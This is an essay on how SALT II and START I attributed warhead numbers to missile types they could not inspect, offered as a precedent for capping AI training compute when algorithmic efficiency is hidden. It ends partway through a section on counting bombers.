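# Worst-Case Counting Rules in Strategic Arms Control as a Precedent for Bounding AI Capability

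## Why warheads and AI training efficiency cannot simply be counted

In nuclear arms control, a counting rule is an agreement to treat every missile of one kind as carrying a set number of warheads, regardless of how many each one actually carries. The United States and the Soviet Union adopted such rules because each could find and count the other's missile silos from space but could not see how many warheads were inside a missile. They included the rules in two treaties on long-range nuclear weapons. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks) in Vienna in June 1979. START I (Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty) followed in 1991 and expired in December 2009.

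Limits on artificial intelligence face a similar difficulty. A government can estimate how many advanced chips a rival owns and how much electricity its data centres draw. It has more trouble estimating how much capability the rival's engineers get out of those chips, because that depends on code, data and experience that stay inside the rival's companies.

### What a satellite can see

A ballistic missile burns its engines early in flight and then coasts most of the way to its target. The treaties distinguish intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which are land-based and have a range of more than 5,500 kilometres, from submarine-launched ballistic missiles (SLBMs). The launcher, which holds and fires the missile, is a tube in the submarine's hull for an SLBM and usually a silo (a shaft in the ground) for an ICBM, though some ICBMs are carried on trucks or trains.

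A warhead travels at the front of the missile in a reentry vehicle, a container that survives the fall back through the atmosphere. START I counts each reentry vehicle as one warhead. The US State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, the glossary annexed to the treaty, defines a warhead only as "a unit of account" for the treaty's limits.

If every missile carried one warhead, counting silos and submarine tubes would be enough. By the 1970s many carried several warheads that could each strike a different target, known as multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs). A small powered platform, the post-boost vehicle, separates from the spent rocket, lines up for the first target, releases a reentry vehicle, then changes course and releases the next. *The START Proposal* (Lowenthal, 1982), a paper for the US Congress, lists three deployed versions of the Soviet SS-18 missile,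 with one, eight and ten reentry vehicles. A photograph of a closed silo does not show which version is inside.

A missile's throw-weight, the weight of the payload it can deliver, physically limits how many warheads it can carry and how heavy they can be. The payload consists of the reentry vehicles, the platform that releases them, and any decoys or other devices for getting past missile defences.

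Each side monitored the other with its own satellites, radars and signal interception, which the treaties call national technical means. All of these worked from outside the other's territory. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* points out that both countries would run these systems with or without a treaty, since they supply ordinary military intelligence. The systems were good at finding large, stationary objects. According to The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites*, photographs from CORONA, the first successful American reconnaissance satellite programme, could reveal buildings, submarines and aircraft. In 1968 US analysts trusted the photographs enough to declare that the Soviet Union had established no new ICBM complexes in the past year.

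Both SALT II and START I assume that each side can observe the other's silos. SALT II, formally the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), bans shelters over silos where they would interfere with the other side's monitoring. START I (US State Department, *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*) begins to count a new silo when its builders have dug the hole and poured the concrete, or twelve months after digging starts, whichever comes first.

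A warhead is hard to monitor because it is small and sits inside the missile, which sits inside the launcher. Lowenthal judged that once a missile is in its launcher, only physical inspection can determine how many MIRVs it has. In 1982 he doubted that the Soviet Union would accept inspection, and was not sure that the United States would. A single inspection would also prove little, since a crew could add warheads after the inspectors left. The first SALT agreement, in 1972, limited launchers instead of missiles or warheads partly because launchers were what each side could monitor.

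A missile's payload is exposed only during flight tests, when the post-boost vehicle releases real reentry vehicles carrying dummy warheads and the other side's radars can follow the release. Test missiles also broadcast telemetry, a stream of measurements of their own performance, which the other side can intercept.

### Three ways to settle on a number

Neither government could count the other's warheads, so the two had to agree on a figure. This figure, called the attributed number, is how many warheads a treaty assigns to each missile of a given type, meaning a class of missiles the treaty treats as identical. The hard part was deciding what to base the number on.

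The Congressional Budget Office's *The Trident II Missile Test Program* gives the clearest short account of the choices. The office wrote it in November 1987, while negotiators in Geneva were working on START. The US Navy was about to fly its new submarine missile, the Trident II, with all twelve warhead places in use for the first time. It planned two versions, one with eight large warheads and one with twelve smaller ones. Some members of Congress worried that the test would leave the missile with an attributed number of twelve.

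The study describes three families of counting rule. The Trident II is a convenient test case because each family gives it a different number.

One family of counting rules attributes to each missile type the most warheads that any missile of that type has released in a flight test. On that basis, the Trident II's warhead count was nine in early November 1987. The Navy had flown the twelve-warhead version once, with nine reentry vehicles and an electronics pod aboard. The flight due later that month would have raised the count to twelve.

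Another rule counts each missile as carrying the most warheads that inspectors have found on any missile of its type. If the Navy had gone on to deploy only the eight-warhead version, inspectors would have found eight.

The remaining family of methods relies on engineering measurements, such as the missile's size, its fuel, and the size and weight of its post-boost vehicle, rather than on tests or deployments. Analysts use these measurements to calculate the most warheads the missile could carry. For the Trident II, that is at least twelve, since the Navy had already built a platform with places for twelve.

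The Congressional Budget Office judged these rules by whether the attributed number matches the number deployed, makes it harder to add warheads in secret, and limits breakout. Breakout means leaving or breaking the treaty and quickly using capacity held in reserve, in this case by loading extra warheads onto missiles already in service.

No rule met all three. A tested maximum falls short because a government might deploy more warheads on a missile than it has ever flown on one, though it would risk the weapon failing. Inspections make secret additions riskier but do not prevent breakout, since a missile with eight warheads and four empty places passes every inspection until the treaty ends. Engineering measurement accounts for breakout but counts some missiles as carrying more warheads than they do.

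Better instruments would not have removed the conflict between counting accurately and limiting breakout. An accurate count gives the number of warheads on a missile today, while breakout depends on how many could be there next month. These numbers differ when a missile has empty places, so no single figure can give both. Lowenthal noted that breakout also matters more as arsenals shrink, because a smaller hidden reserve is then enough to upset the balance.

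The Congressional Budget Office considered counting the two versions of the Trident II separately, as eight warheads and twelve, and found three objections. The Soviet Union would have had trouble telling how many of each version were at sea. The United States could still have converted the eight-warhead version into the twelve-warhead one. The same principle would also have let the Soviet Union claim that some of its SS-18s, which could carry ten warheads, should count as one warhead each, and Washington did not want to concede that.

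By late 1987 negotiators were considering dropping the search for a single rule and bargaining over the number of warheads to count for each missile type. They would then add constraints to make it harder to secretly load extra warheads and to slow breakout. A number reached this way is a political settlement, informed by test data and engineering estimates but not determined by them.

### The hidden factor in AI training

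Developers train a large AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. The total is the model's training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Training compute is an attractive target for anyone who wants to limit how capable AI systems become, because a big training run is hard to hide. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, calls such a run a reasonably visible industrial event that requires chips, power and coordination.

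Researchers have worked out in some detail how a rival might check the use of large-scale compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) splits the job into confirming that declared uses comply with the rules and confirming that there are no undeclared uses. Developers would declare their uses through technology that lets them demonstrate compliance without revealing secrets such as model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives separate methods for two goals, locating chips and determining whether known chips are being used for a large training run.

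These checks would be incomplete, because a hidden cluster of chips might escape detection and a developer could spread one run across several firms or countries. Daley considers it conjecture that monitors could separate evidence of compliance from the secrets around it when the adversary is a state. Still, training compute is a physical quantity and, like a silo, leaves physical traces.

AI training efficiency cannot simply be counted. Two developers can spend the same compute and end up with models of very different capability, because one has better methods or better data. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. The efficiency multiplier expresses it as a factor relative to an agreed reference method. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency multiplier. For example, a developer that spends 10²⁵ FLOP with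 methods four times as efficient as the reference has an effective compute of 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is the amount the reference method would need to match the result.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter essay from a research group that tracks AI trends, explains the idea with a graph of capability against training compute. Each training method appears as a rising line, and a better method moves the line to the left because it reaches the same capability with less compute, or more capability with the same compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) expresses this as Y = F(A × C), where Y is the model's time horizon (roughly the length of task it can complete half the time), A is the efficiency multiplier and C is training compute. The paper assumes almost nothing about the function F, but because A and C enter only as a product, a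 developer that halves its compute and doubles its efficiency gets the same time horizon as before.

A limit on compute alone therefore misses gains from better algorithms. Suppose a treaty capped training runs at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to rule out whatever the reference method could produce above that level. The developer in the example, at 10²⁵ FLOP, would pass every inspection of its chips and still have twice the effective compute the cap was meant to allow. Daley makes the same point, that better algorithms might let a compliant run produce the outcome the threshold was meant to prevent.

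The multiplier is also hard to observe. Epoch AI argues that much of the apparent algorithmic progress may really come from better training data, including filtered and machine-written text, so the secrets lie in datasets as well as code. Companies withhold this knowledge even from readers of audits they have agreed to. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the independent evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at the developer Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

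Some AI labs have become more open. Late in 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic published curves of their models' pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. When releasing Anthropic's curve, Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that labs rarely share this kind of data. However, loss over time shows how good the models have become, not how much compute or which methods were used to train them.

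An inspector can open a missile and count its reentry vehicles, but an efficiency multiplier exists only as a comparison between two training methods, and it can change with the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore defines the gain as a function of compute and gives a multiplier only at a stated reference scale. Epoch AI cites that paper's finding that the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. Outsiders' estimates of how fast efficiency improves are correspondingly uncertain. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* puts the gain at about sixfold a year, but the error bars on published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

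A country's warhead total is its number of missiles multiplied by the warheads on each, and a developer's effective compute is its training compute multiplied by its efficiency. In both cases, a rival can roughly observe the first factor but not the second. Arms controllers replaced the hidden factor with an agreed number. AI rivals might be able to do the same by agreeing on an efficiency multiplier high enough to cover the best methods either of them might have, then setting the compute limit so that even this worst case stays below the level they fear.

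SALT II limited launchers and set no ceiling on total warheads, but it froze the number of reentry vehicles on existing ICBM types at the largest number carried in tests. START I did cap warheads, at 6,000 a side. It counted existing missile types at numbers the negotiators had written into an accompanying memorandum, and new types at the tested maximum. The common summary that both treaties counted every missile at its tested maximum is therefore wrong.

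## SALT II: how one flight test classified a whole missile type

In November 1974 Gerald Ford and Leonid Brezhnev met at Vladivostok and agreed on the outline of SALT II. Each side could have 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which at most 1,320 could carry MIRVs. To make the second limit useful, the two governments had to agree on how to tell which launchers it covered. The Soviet Union tested each of its three new land-based missiles, the SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19, both with a single warhead and with MIRVs.

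Because a closed silo hid which version of a missile was inside, the negotiators classified the whole type instead of each missile. Lowenthal gives the rule its informal name, "Once MIRVed, all MIRVed".

### From a flight test to a place under the ceiling

Under *SALT II* (1979), a missile type counts as MIRVed if its owner has flight-tested it with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, even if the owner has also tested it with one. The rule consists of one sentence in Article II and a set of agreed statements that Carter and Brezhnev signed along with the treaty. To be independently targetable, reentry vehicles must manoeuvre to separate aim points along unrelated trajectories after they leave the booster. A missile that only scatters a cluster of warheads around one target does not qualify.

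The treaty names seven MIRVed missile types, three American and four Soviet. It records single-warhead tests for all four Soviet types and none of the American ones, so in 1979 the wording on single warheads mattered only to the Soviet Union.

The treaty then extends the rule from missiles to their launchers. If one side has developed and tested a launcher for a MIRVed missile, every launcher of that type counts as a MIRVed launcher, except those used only for tests and training. The treaty also treats any launcher that contains a MIRVed missile as one developed and tested for launching MIRVed missiles. On a literal reading, loading a single MIRVed missile into an older type of silo would have made every silo of that type count as a MIRVed launcher.

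All of these launchers then fall under a set of nested ceilings:

- 2,400 for ICBM launchers, SLBM launchers, heavy bombers and long-range ballistic missiles carried by aircraft, dropping to 2,250 from January 1981.
- 1,320 within that total for everything MIRVed, plus heavy bombers equipped for cruise missiles with a range of more than 600 kilometres.
- 1,200 within the 1,320 for MIRVed missiles alone.
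- 820 within the 1,200 for launchers of MIRVed ICBMs.

Each side could choose its own mix within these limits. An SS-18 with one very large warhead counted against all four ceilings, just as an SS-18 with ten did.

The treaty made it difficult for a government to escape the counting rule by calling its single-warhead version a different missile. Each side could flight-test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, and a missile was new if it differed from existing ones in its number of stages or kind of propellant, or by more than five percent in its length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. The drafters added that carrying fewer warheads did not break the five percent limit, even if the missile became much lighter, so a lightly loaded SS-18 still counted as an SS-18.

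In September 1977, Carter described a loophole in the rule to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko. One side could test a new missile with a single warhead and later install MIRVs that it had already tested on another missile. The new type would not count as MIRVed because it had never flown with MIRVs. Carter proposed stopping tests of all new ICBMs. Gromyko replied that he had understood each side could tell the two kinds of test apart, and asked since when the United States was "a technically underdeveloped country". This did not quite answer Carter, because telling the tests apart would not help if the MIRVs were installed later. The final treaty's limit of one new ICBM type narrowed the loophole but did not close it.

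### Washington's rule, and Moscow's price for it

According to Lowenthal, the United States had long urged this rule before the Soviet Union accepted it. The Soviet side gave way in stages. In a July briefing paper, *National Security Council Meeting on SALT Issues*, Kissinger (1975) called it "a major move" that Moscow had agreed to count missiles tested with both MIRVs and single warheads. This agreement settled the matter for missiles but not for launchers, which the treaty would actually limit.

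A year later, in autumn 1976, Fred Iklé told Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Iklé)* that the Soviet delegation in Geneva would now count all SS-17, SS-18 and SS-19 launchers under the 1,320 limit, except those at two missile fields.

In the Soviet minutes of his meeting with Carter on 23 September 1977, *Record of Conversation between Soviet Foreign Minister Gromyko and President Carter* (1977), Gromyko listed among Moscow's "big concessions" the rule that if a missile had been tested "even once" with MIRVs, all missiles of its type would count as MIRVed. Carter answered that the concession was not one-sided, because without the rule someone would have to check every missile. Gromyko insisted that it was a concession and that Washington had appreciated it as one at the time.

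Both sides had a case. The rule spared the two countries equally from foreign inspectors, but the missiles that came in two versions were Soviet, so any overcounting would fall on the Soviet side.

### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The two exceptions were Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, missile fields in Soviet Ukraine. Iklé put the total there at 180 launchers, all of the kind that American analysts associated with the MIRVed SS-19. Intelligence indicated that some held SS-19s and others the older SS-11, which had no MIRVs, but there was no hard evidence of how many held each. The Soviet delegation said that more than half of the 180 held missiles without MIRVs. Iklé was somewhat reassured to learn that the problem was confined to these two fields.

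Under the American reading of the rule, all 180 silos should count because they looked like SS-19 silos. On 23 September 1977, Carter asked for the two fields to be counted under the ceiling of 820 MIRVed ICBMs.

Gromyko came back four days later. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he called the issue "artificially contrived" and maintained that American satellites and other technical means could distinguish MIRVed launchers from the rest by plainly visible features. He then gave way, repeating the word "all" for emphasis, and said the decision had been "quite painful".

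He also said that in return the Soviet Union expected no separate limit on how many of its heavy missiles, the SS-18s, could carry MIRVs. The existing cap of 308 on their launchers stayed in place, and under the deal all 308 could have MIRVs.

If the Soviet account of the mix was accurate, the rule counted more than 90 non-MIRVed launchers as MIRVed, about 11 percent of the 820 MIRVed ICBM launchers the treaty allowed. The Soviet Union could still make use of that allowance by replacing the SS-11s with SS-19s, which would not add to the count.

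The resulting clause names the two areas and counts all ICBM launchers there as MIRVed. It leaves open whether the silos were distinguishable, so Gromyko could go on believing that they were, and the Americans did not have to rely on his belief.

### Paying to be told apart

SALT II allowed a country to exclude an item from its type if the item had observable differences, meaning visible design features that let the other side see that it lacked the capability in question. Without such exclusions, counting by type would be hard to accept.

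The treaty made such differences compulsory for silos in the future. If either side built or converted launchers, or significantly changed their visible structure, after the treaty entered into force, the launchers for MIRVed missiles had to look different from the others on the outside. Submarines with MIRVed missiles likewise had to look different from those without. Work already under way at signature was exempt. Gromyko had claimed that one could tell the silos apart by looking, and the negotiators in effect made this a building requirement to avoid another case like Derazhnya.

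The rules for bombers were more elaborate. Every aircraft of a listed type, such as the American B-52 or the Soviet Tupolev-95, counted as a heavy bomber. An aircraft built on the same design was exempt only if it had "functionally related observable differences", features that showed it could not perform a heavy bomber's mission. The other side had to be able to verify these features by national technical means, though the owner could cooperate to make this easier.

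This provision applied to 31 Soviet Myasishchev aircraft, a heavy bomber type that NATO called the Bison, which were flying as refuelling tankers. The treaty required the Soviet Union to give each aircraft functionally related differences within six months of entry into force.

A weaker standard applied to existing heavy bombers that did not carry long-range cruise missiles. They only had to look different from the bombers that did, even if the difference would not prevent them from carrying the missiles. Less was at stake because these aircraft counted as heavy bombers under the overall ceiling either way. The distinction only determined whether they also counted toward the limit of 1,320.

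The drafters used a similar approach for cruise missiles themselves. If one missile of a type could fly more than 600 kilometres, all missiles of that type counted as long-range, except shorter-range ones that were visibly different. Range meant the distance the missile could cover before it ran out of fuel, so testing it over shorter distances would not change its classification.

The two sides agreed to count the Tupolev-142, a submarine-hunting aircraft closely related to the Tupolev-95, as a separate type in its current form, without requiring visible differences. They added that this exemption set no precedent.

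In all the other cases the burden of proof was on the owner. The Soviet Union had to modify a Myasishchev until anyone could see that it was not a bomber, without the United States having to prove that it was.

### The freeze on warheads per missile

The type rule determined only whether a missile was MIRVed, so a missile with three warheads and a missile with ten each counted as one. Without further limits, either side could have kept adding warheads to its MIRVed missiles while staying under every ceiling.

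Under a separate rule in Article IV, paragraph 10, neither side could flight-test or deploy an existing ICBM type with more reentry vehicles than the largest number it had carried in a test by 1 May 1979. Other clauses restricted testing to stop either side from practicing the release of more. The treaty lists these maximums using Soviet names for the Soviet missiles, while the table uses the American names.

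| Missile | Owner | Launched from | Most reentry vehicles in a test | Most the treaty allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | United States | Land | 7 | 7, cut to 3 by a separate promise |
| Poseidon C-3 | United States | Submarine | 14 | 14 |
| Trident C-4 | United States | Submarine | 7 | 14 |
| SS-17 | Soviet Union | Land | 4 | 4 |
| SS-19 | Soviet Union | Land | 6 | 6 |
| SS-18 | Soviet Union | Land | 10 | 10 |
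| SS-N-18 | Soviet Union | Submarine | 7 | 14 |

The last two columns differ for two of the submarine missiles because the freeze by type covered only ICBMs. SLBMs had a single cap of fourteen warheads, the highest number either side had tested on any SLBM. The Trident C-4 had flown with seven and could legally have carried up to fourteen.

Each side could introduce one new ICBM type, which could carry at most ten warheads, again the highest number either side had tested on an ICBM. The limit for that type would then be fixed at whatever number it had carried by its twenty-fifth test flight or its last flight before deployment, whichever came first.

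The Minuteman III was an exception. The United States had tested it with seven reentry vehicles but had never deployed it with more than three. It declared in the treaty that it had no plans to test or deploy the missile with more than three, and would not do so while the treaty lasted. For this one missile, the parties relied on the owner's statement about what it had deployed instead of the tested maximum.

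By Lowenthal's figures, the 550 Minuteman IIIs carried 1,650 warheads at three each and would have carried 3,850 at seven. The Soviet Union could watch for tests with more than three but could not see inside the silos. It could accept the American promise to keep to three partly because the treaty did not limit the total number of warheads. Each Minuteman III silo counted once toward the limit on MIRVed launchers, whether its missile carried three warheads or seven. Lowenthal thought either side would find such a promise very difficult to accept once arsenals were smaller.

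### A limit on launchers that left the total open

Articles III and V count launchers and bombers, and Article IV limits how many warheads one missile may carry, but none of these provisions counts total warheads. The total had to be calculated by multiplying the two, and it depended on which missiles each side chose to build. On paper, a side that used its full allowance of 1,200 MIRVed missiles for submarine missiles with fourteen warheads each could have had 16,800 warheads on them.

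Opponents of the treaty calculated the warhead totals themselves. In *Brown's Deceit on Warhead Limits*, an attack on Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, the conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly complained that neither government wanted the totals in the text. She worked out that the Soviet Union could put 3,080 warheads on 308 SS-18s and 3,072 on 512 SS-19s, a total of 6,152, compared with 1,650 on the American Minuteman IIIs. The Soviet figure is a correct maximum for those two missiles, but the American one leaves out the new ICBM with up to ten warheads that the treaty also allowed.

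The treaty came closest to capping a worst-case total in its rule for cruise missiles on bombers. Each bomber counted as carrying the most cruise missiles that any bomber of its type was equipped for, and the sum could not exceed 28 times the number of bombers equipped for cruise missiles. But the limit rose with every such bomber a side added, so it capped the average load, not the total.

SALT II capped the number of launchers and froze the number of warheads per missile, but it did not cap their product, the total number of warheads. A limit on effective compute would have to cap the product of its factors.

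### Observed but never in force

Carter sent the treaty to the Senate on 22 June 1979, where it met considerable resistance. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan that December, he asked the Senate to delay considering it. According to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*, a history by the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), both governments then announced that they would comply as long as the other did, and in 1981 the United States said that it would not ratify the treaty, which left only a political commitment.

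That commitment lasted for several years, but complaints grew, and in 1984 each government accused the other of violations. On 27 May 1986 Ronald Reagan announced that the United States would no longer abide by the limits. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II* (2022) lists his reasons as a second new type of Soviet ICBM, too many delivery vehicles, and encryption of test telemetry. These reasons did not include a charge that the Soviet Union had put MIRVs on missiles that the type rule treated as single-warhead.

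The United States exceeded the 1,320 ceiling as it equipped more B-52s with cruise missiles, and by the end of 1989 it was 61 over. According to NTI, the Soviet Union was then still under all the MIRV ceilings but above the overall limit of 2,250.

SALT II is reasonable evidence that two rivals can keep to ceilings that count by type, even without a binding treaty. The evidence that they can keep to rules requiring observable differences is much thinner. The six-month period for modifying the Myasishchev tankers and the requirement that new silos look different were both to start when the treaty entered into force. It never did, and START I superseded it in 1991.

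## START I: an agreed warhead number for each missile type

START I put a ceiling on the product that SALT II had left open. It gave every type of missile and bomber an attributed number, set rules for counting the missiles and bombers themselves, and limited the sum. George Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Moscow on 31 July 1991. Article II of the *START I Treaty* gave each side seven years from entry into force to get down to four main limits:

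- 1,600 deployed ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers together, of which at most 154 could be heavy ICBMs. Only the Soviet Union had any of these, the SS-18s.
- 6,000 warheads attributed to those missiles and bombers.
- 4,900 warheads, within the 6,000, attributed to ballistic missiles. Of these, at most 1,540 could be on heavy ICBMs and 1,100 on mobile ones.
- 3,600 tonnes of throw-weight for all deployed ballistic missiles.

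According to the US government's official *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, available from the Federation of American Scientists, the United States had 10,563 warheads under the treaty's counting rules in September 1990 and the Soviet Union had 10,271, so each had to give up a little over 40 percent. Only the Soviet Union had to cut throw-weight, of which it had 6,626 tonnes to the American 2,361.

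### From launchers to a total

The count starts with deployed launchers, which satellites can see. Each launcher counts as containing one missile, even when it is empty. A missile removed from its silo but kept at the base still counts as being in the silo, so it is neither missed nor counted twice. Each missile counts as carrying the number of warheads attributed to its type. In September 1990, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. and Russian/Soviet Strategic Nuclear Forces*, the United States had 500 Minuteman IIIs at three warheads each (1,500) and 192 Poseidons at ten each (1,920). The total is the sum for all missile types plus the warheads counted for bombers.

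Nobody has to open a missile to calculate this total, but it counts attributed warheads and can be higher or lower than the actual number. Some Soviet SS-11s carried three reentry vehicles, but these could not be aimed at separate targets, and the treaty counted each missile as one warhead. This exception covered only the SS-11, and a new missile with the same arrangement would have counted as three.

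Warheads in storage did not count toward the 6,000 limit. The Washington Post reported in April 1990 that American reserves of bomber and submarine weapons were typically 10 to 15 percent of the deployed number, and that the accord did not prohibit them. The limit also excluded long-range nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines. Each side promised in a separate political declaration to deploy no more than 880 of them.

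### Bargaining over existing missiles

Article III, paragraph 4, sets two rules for counting warheads on missiles. A missile type that existed at signature counts as carrying the number of warheads listed for it in the Memorandum of Understanding, a shared database of both sides' forces. A later type counts as carrying the maximum number with which it has been tested.

This division goes back to an argument in December 1987, when Reagan and Gorbachev were meeting in Washington. A working group led by Paul Nitze for the United States and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev for the Soviet Union was drafting language on warheads. According to the State Department record of 9 December, the Soviet draft would have used flight tests to set the warhead number for existing missiles. The Americans wanted each side to declare a number and let inspectors check it. For example, a Soviet inspector might choose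 a submarine and ask to see the missile in tube 8, and the crew would take it ashore and show how many warheads it held.

Akhromeyev called this excellent but objected that it left a risk of breakout. He argued that inspections would work while relations were good, but that if relations soured, a side that had tested a missile with more warheads than it declared could quickly load the extra ones, going from 10 to 16, for example. He asked why anyone would test a missile with 12 or 14 warheads if they meant to deploy it with 10. Admiral Howe, on the American side, granted that the objection was correct in theory, but the United States wanted to stay free to modernise its missiles and, if necessary, to test them with more warheads than it deployed.

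Ronald Lehman, another American negotiator, then suggested that the Soviet method might be useful for new missile types, and that the two sides should be able to agree on a warhead number for existing ones. The treaty eventually took almost exactly that approach.

The two sides quickly agreed on numbers for existing types. A draft in the State Department files from the same summit has the American figures but blanks beside the Soviet submarine missiles, and Nitze asked whether he could have the missing numbers by the next morning. The leaders' joint statement of 10 December lists the number of warheads assumed to be deployed on each missile type on both sides (Reagan Library, 1987). Their statement from Moscow in June 1988 confirmed these figures and left new types to further negotiation (Reagan Library, 1988).

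For each missile type, the table gives the largest number of warheads carried in tests by May 1979, as recorded in SALT II; the number the leaders agreed on in 1987; and the number in force under START I. The last column is from the Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1992).

| Missile | Owner | Tested maximum, 1979 | Agreed number, 1987 | START I number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman III | United States | 7 | 3 | 3 |
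| Poseidon | United States | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Trident I | United States | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| SS-18 | Soviet Union | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| SS-N-18 | Soviet Union | 7 | 7 | 3 |

The Soviet land-based missiles had the same warhead numbers whether the negotiators used tests or declarations. The SS-18 had ten either way, and of the two missiles that are not in the table, the SS-17 stayed at four and the SS-19 at six. Akhromeyev's demand to count by tests would not have raised the Soviet warhead count for these missiles.

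In September 1990 the United States had 500 Minuteman III, 192 Poseidon and 384 Trident I missiles. They came to 6,492 warheads at the START I numbers and would have come to 8,876 at the 1979 maximums. The declared numbers, which the United States preferred, therefore lowered its count by almost 2,400 warheads on these three types alone, about two-fifths of the 6,000 limit.

The Trident I's number moved the other way. It carried seven warheads in the 1979 tests, but in 1987 both governments considered it deployed with eight, an increase that SALT II permitted. A count based on the 1979 tests would therefore have been 384 warheads too low. A tested maximum reflects only the tests up to a certain date, and the owner can raise it with further tests.

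The START I numbers for existing missiles are not worst-case figures. The number for the Minuteman III is less than half of what the missile had already carried in flight. The Post reported that two newer submarine missiles, the Soviet SS-N-23 and the American Trident II, were also counted at fewer warheads than their tested maximum. The numbers were upper limits because neither side could test or deploy a missile with more warheads than its attributed number, and inspectors could check the deployed missiles.

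### New missiles and the 40 percent floor

The parties could not negotiate a warhead number in the same way for a missile that did not exist yet, so flight tests were used to set it. If the post-boost vehicle performed the manoeuvre for releasing a reentry vehicle but released nothing, that still counted as one release. Releasing a decoy did not count, provided that the manoeuvre looked different from the one for a reentry vehicle.

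The owner chooses what to test, however. A government could build a missile able to carry eight warheads, fly it only with two, and have it count as two. The treaty deals with this through what negotiators called the 40 percent rule, which sets a floor under the attributed number. Take 40 percent of the missile's accountable throw-weight, meaning the throw-weight worked out by the treaty's agreed procedures. Divide it by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle that has flown on that type, and round down. In symbols:

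N = max(T, ⌊0.4 × W ÷ m⌋)

Here N is the attributed number, T is the largest number of reentry vehicles in a test, W is the accountable throw-weight, m is the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested, and the half-brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose a new missile has an accountable throw-weight of 2,500 kilograms and its lightest reentry vehicle weighs 150 kilograms. Forty percent of 2,500 is 1,000, and 1,000 divided by 150 is 6.67, so the missile counts as at least six warheads. It counts as six even if its owner has tested it with only two, but if its owner has tested it with eight, it counts as eight.

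The floor therefore depends both on how much the rocket can lift and on what its owner has chosen to test, because m comes from flight tests. If the owner flew no reentry vehicle lighter than 300 kilograms on this missile, the floor would fall to three, but the owner would then have no lighter reentry vehicle tested on it.

The 40 percent figure was a compromise. According to the Federation of American Scientists commentary, modern missiles use roughly half of their throw-weight for reentry vehicles and the rest for fuel, guidance and the platform that releases the vehicles. Some Soviet designs were less efficient, and Moscow insisted on 40 percent so that the rule could never attribute more warheads to a missile than it could carry. At 50 percent, the missile in the example would count as eight warheads instead of six. The rule was meant to prevent implausibly low numbers, and a modern missile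 could still have room for a couple more warheads than it was counted as carrying.

The overall limit on throw-weight did not close this gap either. A side that used 40 percent of its 3,600 tonnes for 150-kilogram reentry vehicles could lift 9,600 of them, almost twice the 4,900 warheads it was allowed on ballistic missiles.

The floor applied to every new type with a single reentry vehicle, and to new types with several if the front section that carried them followed an existing design. For a "fundamentally new design", the two governments would decide whether the rule should apply in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, the treaty's standing forum for disputes. Until they agreed, each missile would count only as the largest number of reentry vehicles it had been tested with, and each side could have no more than two such types. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article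 Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements* shows that the category was narrow. It excluded any missile whose platform released reentry vehicles one after another at different targets, which is how MIRVs normally work, and the other side had to be able to see the new design features with its national technical means.

Much also depended on what counted as a new type. The attributed number of an existing type could go down but never up, so a side that wanted more warheads on a missile needed a new one, and even that could have at most ten. The Federation of American Scientists' *START* (1991), an official summary, lists the changes that made a missile new:

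- a different number of stages or a different kind of propellant
- a change of 10 percent in its length, the length of its first stage, or its launch weight
- a change of 5 percent in its diameter
- an increase of 21 percent in its throw-weight together with a change of 5 percent in the length of its first stage

American negotiators saw that a country could game the throw-weight test by choosing a shorter flight. A rocket can carry more over a shorter distance, so much the same missile might produce a higher figure. The Soviet SS-25 had already flown more than 10,000 kilometres with its heaviest payload. The rules let some new missiles qualify with a flight of 10,000 kilometres, but a country claiming that a missile was new by comparison with the SS-25 had to demonstrate the extra throw-weight over 11,000 kilometres.

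### Bombers at a discount

A missile's attributed number was the most warheads it could legally carry. The treaty counted bombers, however, at fewer weapons than they were able and allowed to carry, as both governments knew.

In the same working group in December 1987, the United States proposed counting six cruise missiles per bomber and capping the actual load at 20. Lehman argued that an aircraft's load changes from day to day with its fuel and equipment, so nobody could establish how many cruise missiles a particular bomber had aboard. Viktor Karpov, on the Soviet side, asked whether a bomber that carried 12 could still count as six. The Americans confirmed that it could.

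Akhromeyev objected that the arrangement favoured the United States. American bombers could use bases closer to their targets, such as those in Spain and Guam, so they would need less fuel and could carry more weapons. Soviet bombers would have to fly from the Soviet Union and back, and he thought the older ones might be able to carry six cruise missiles. He wanted to count what bombers had carried in flight tests.

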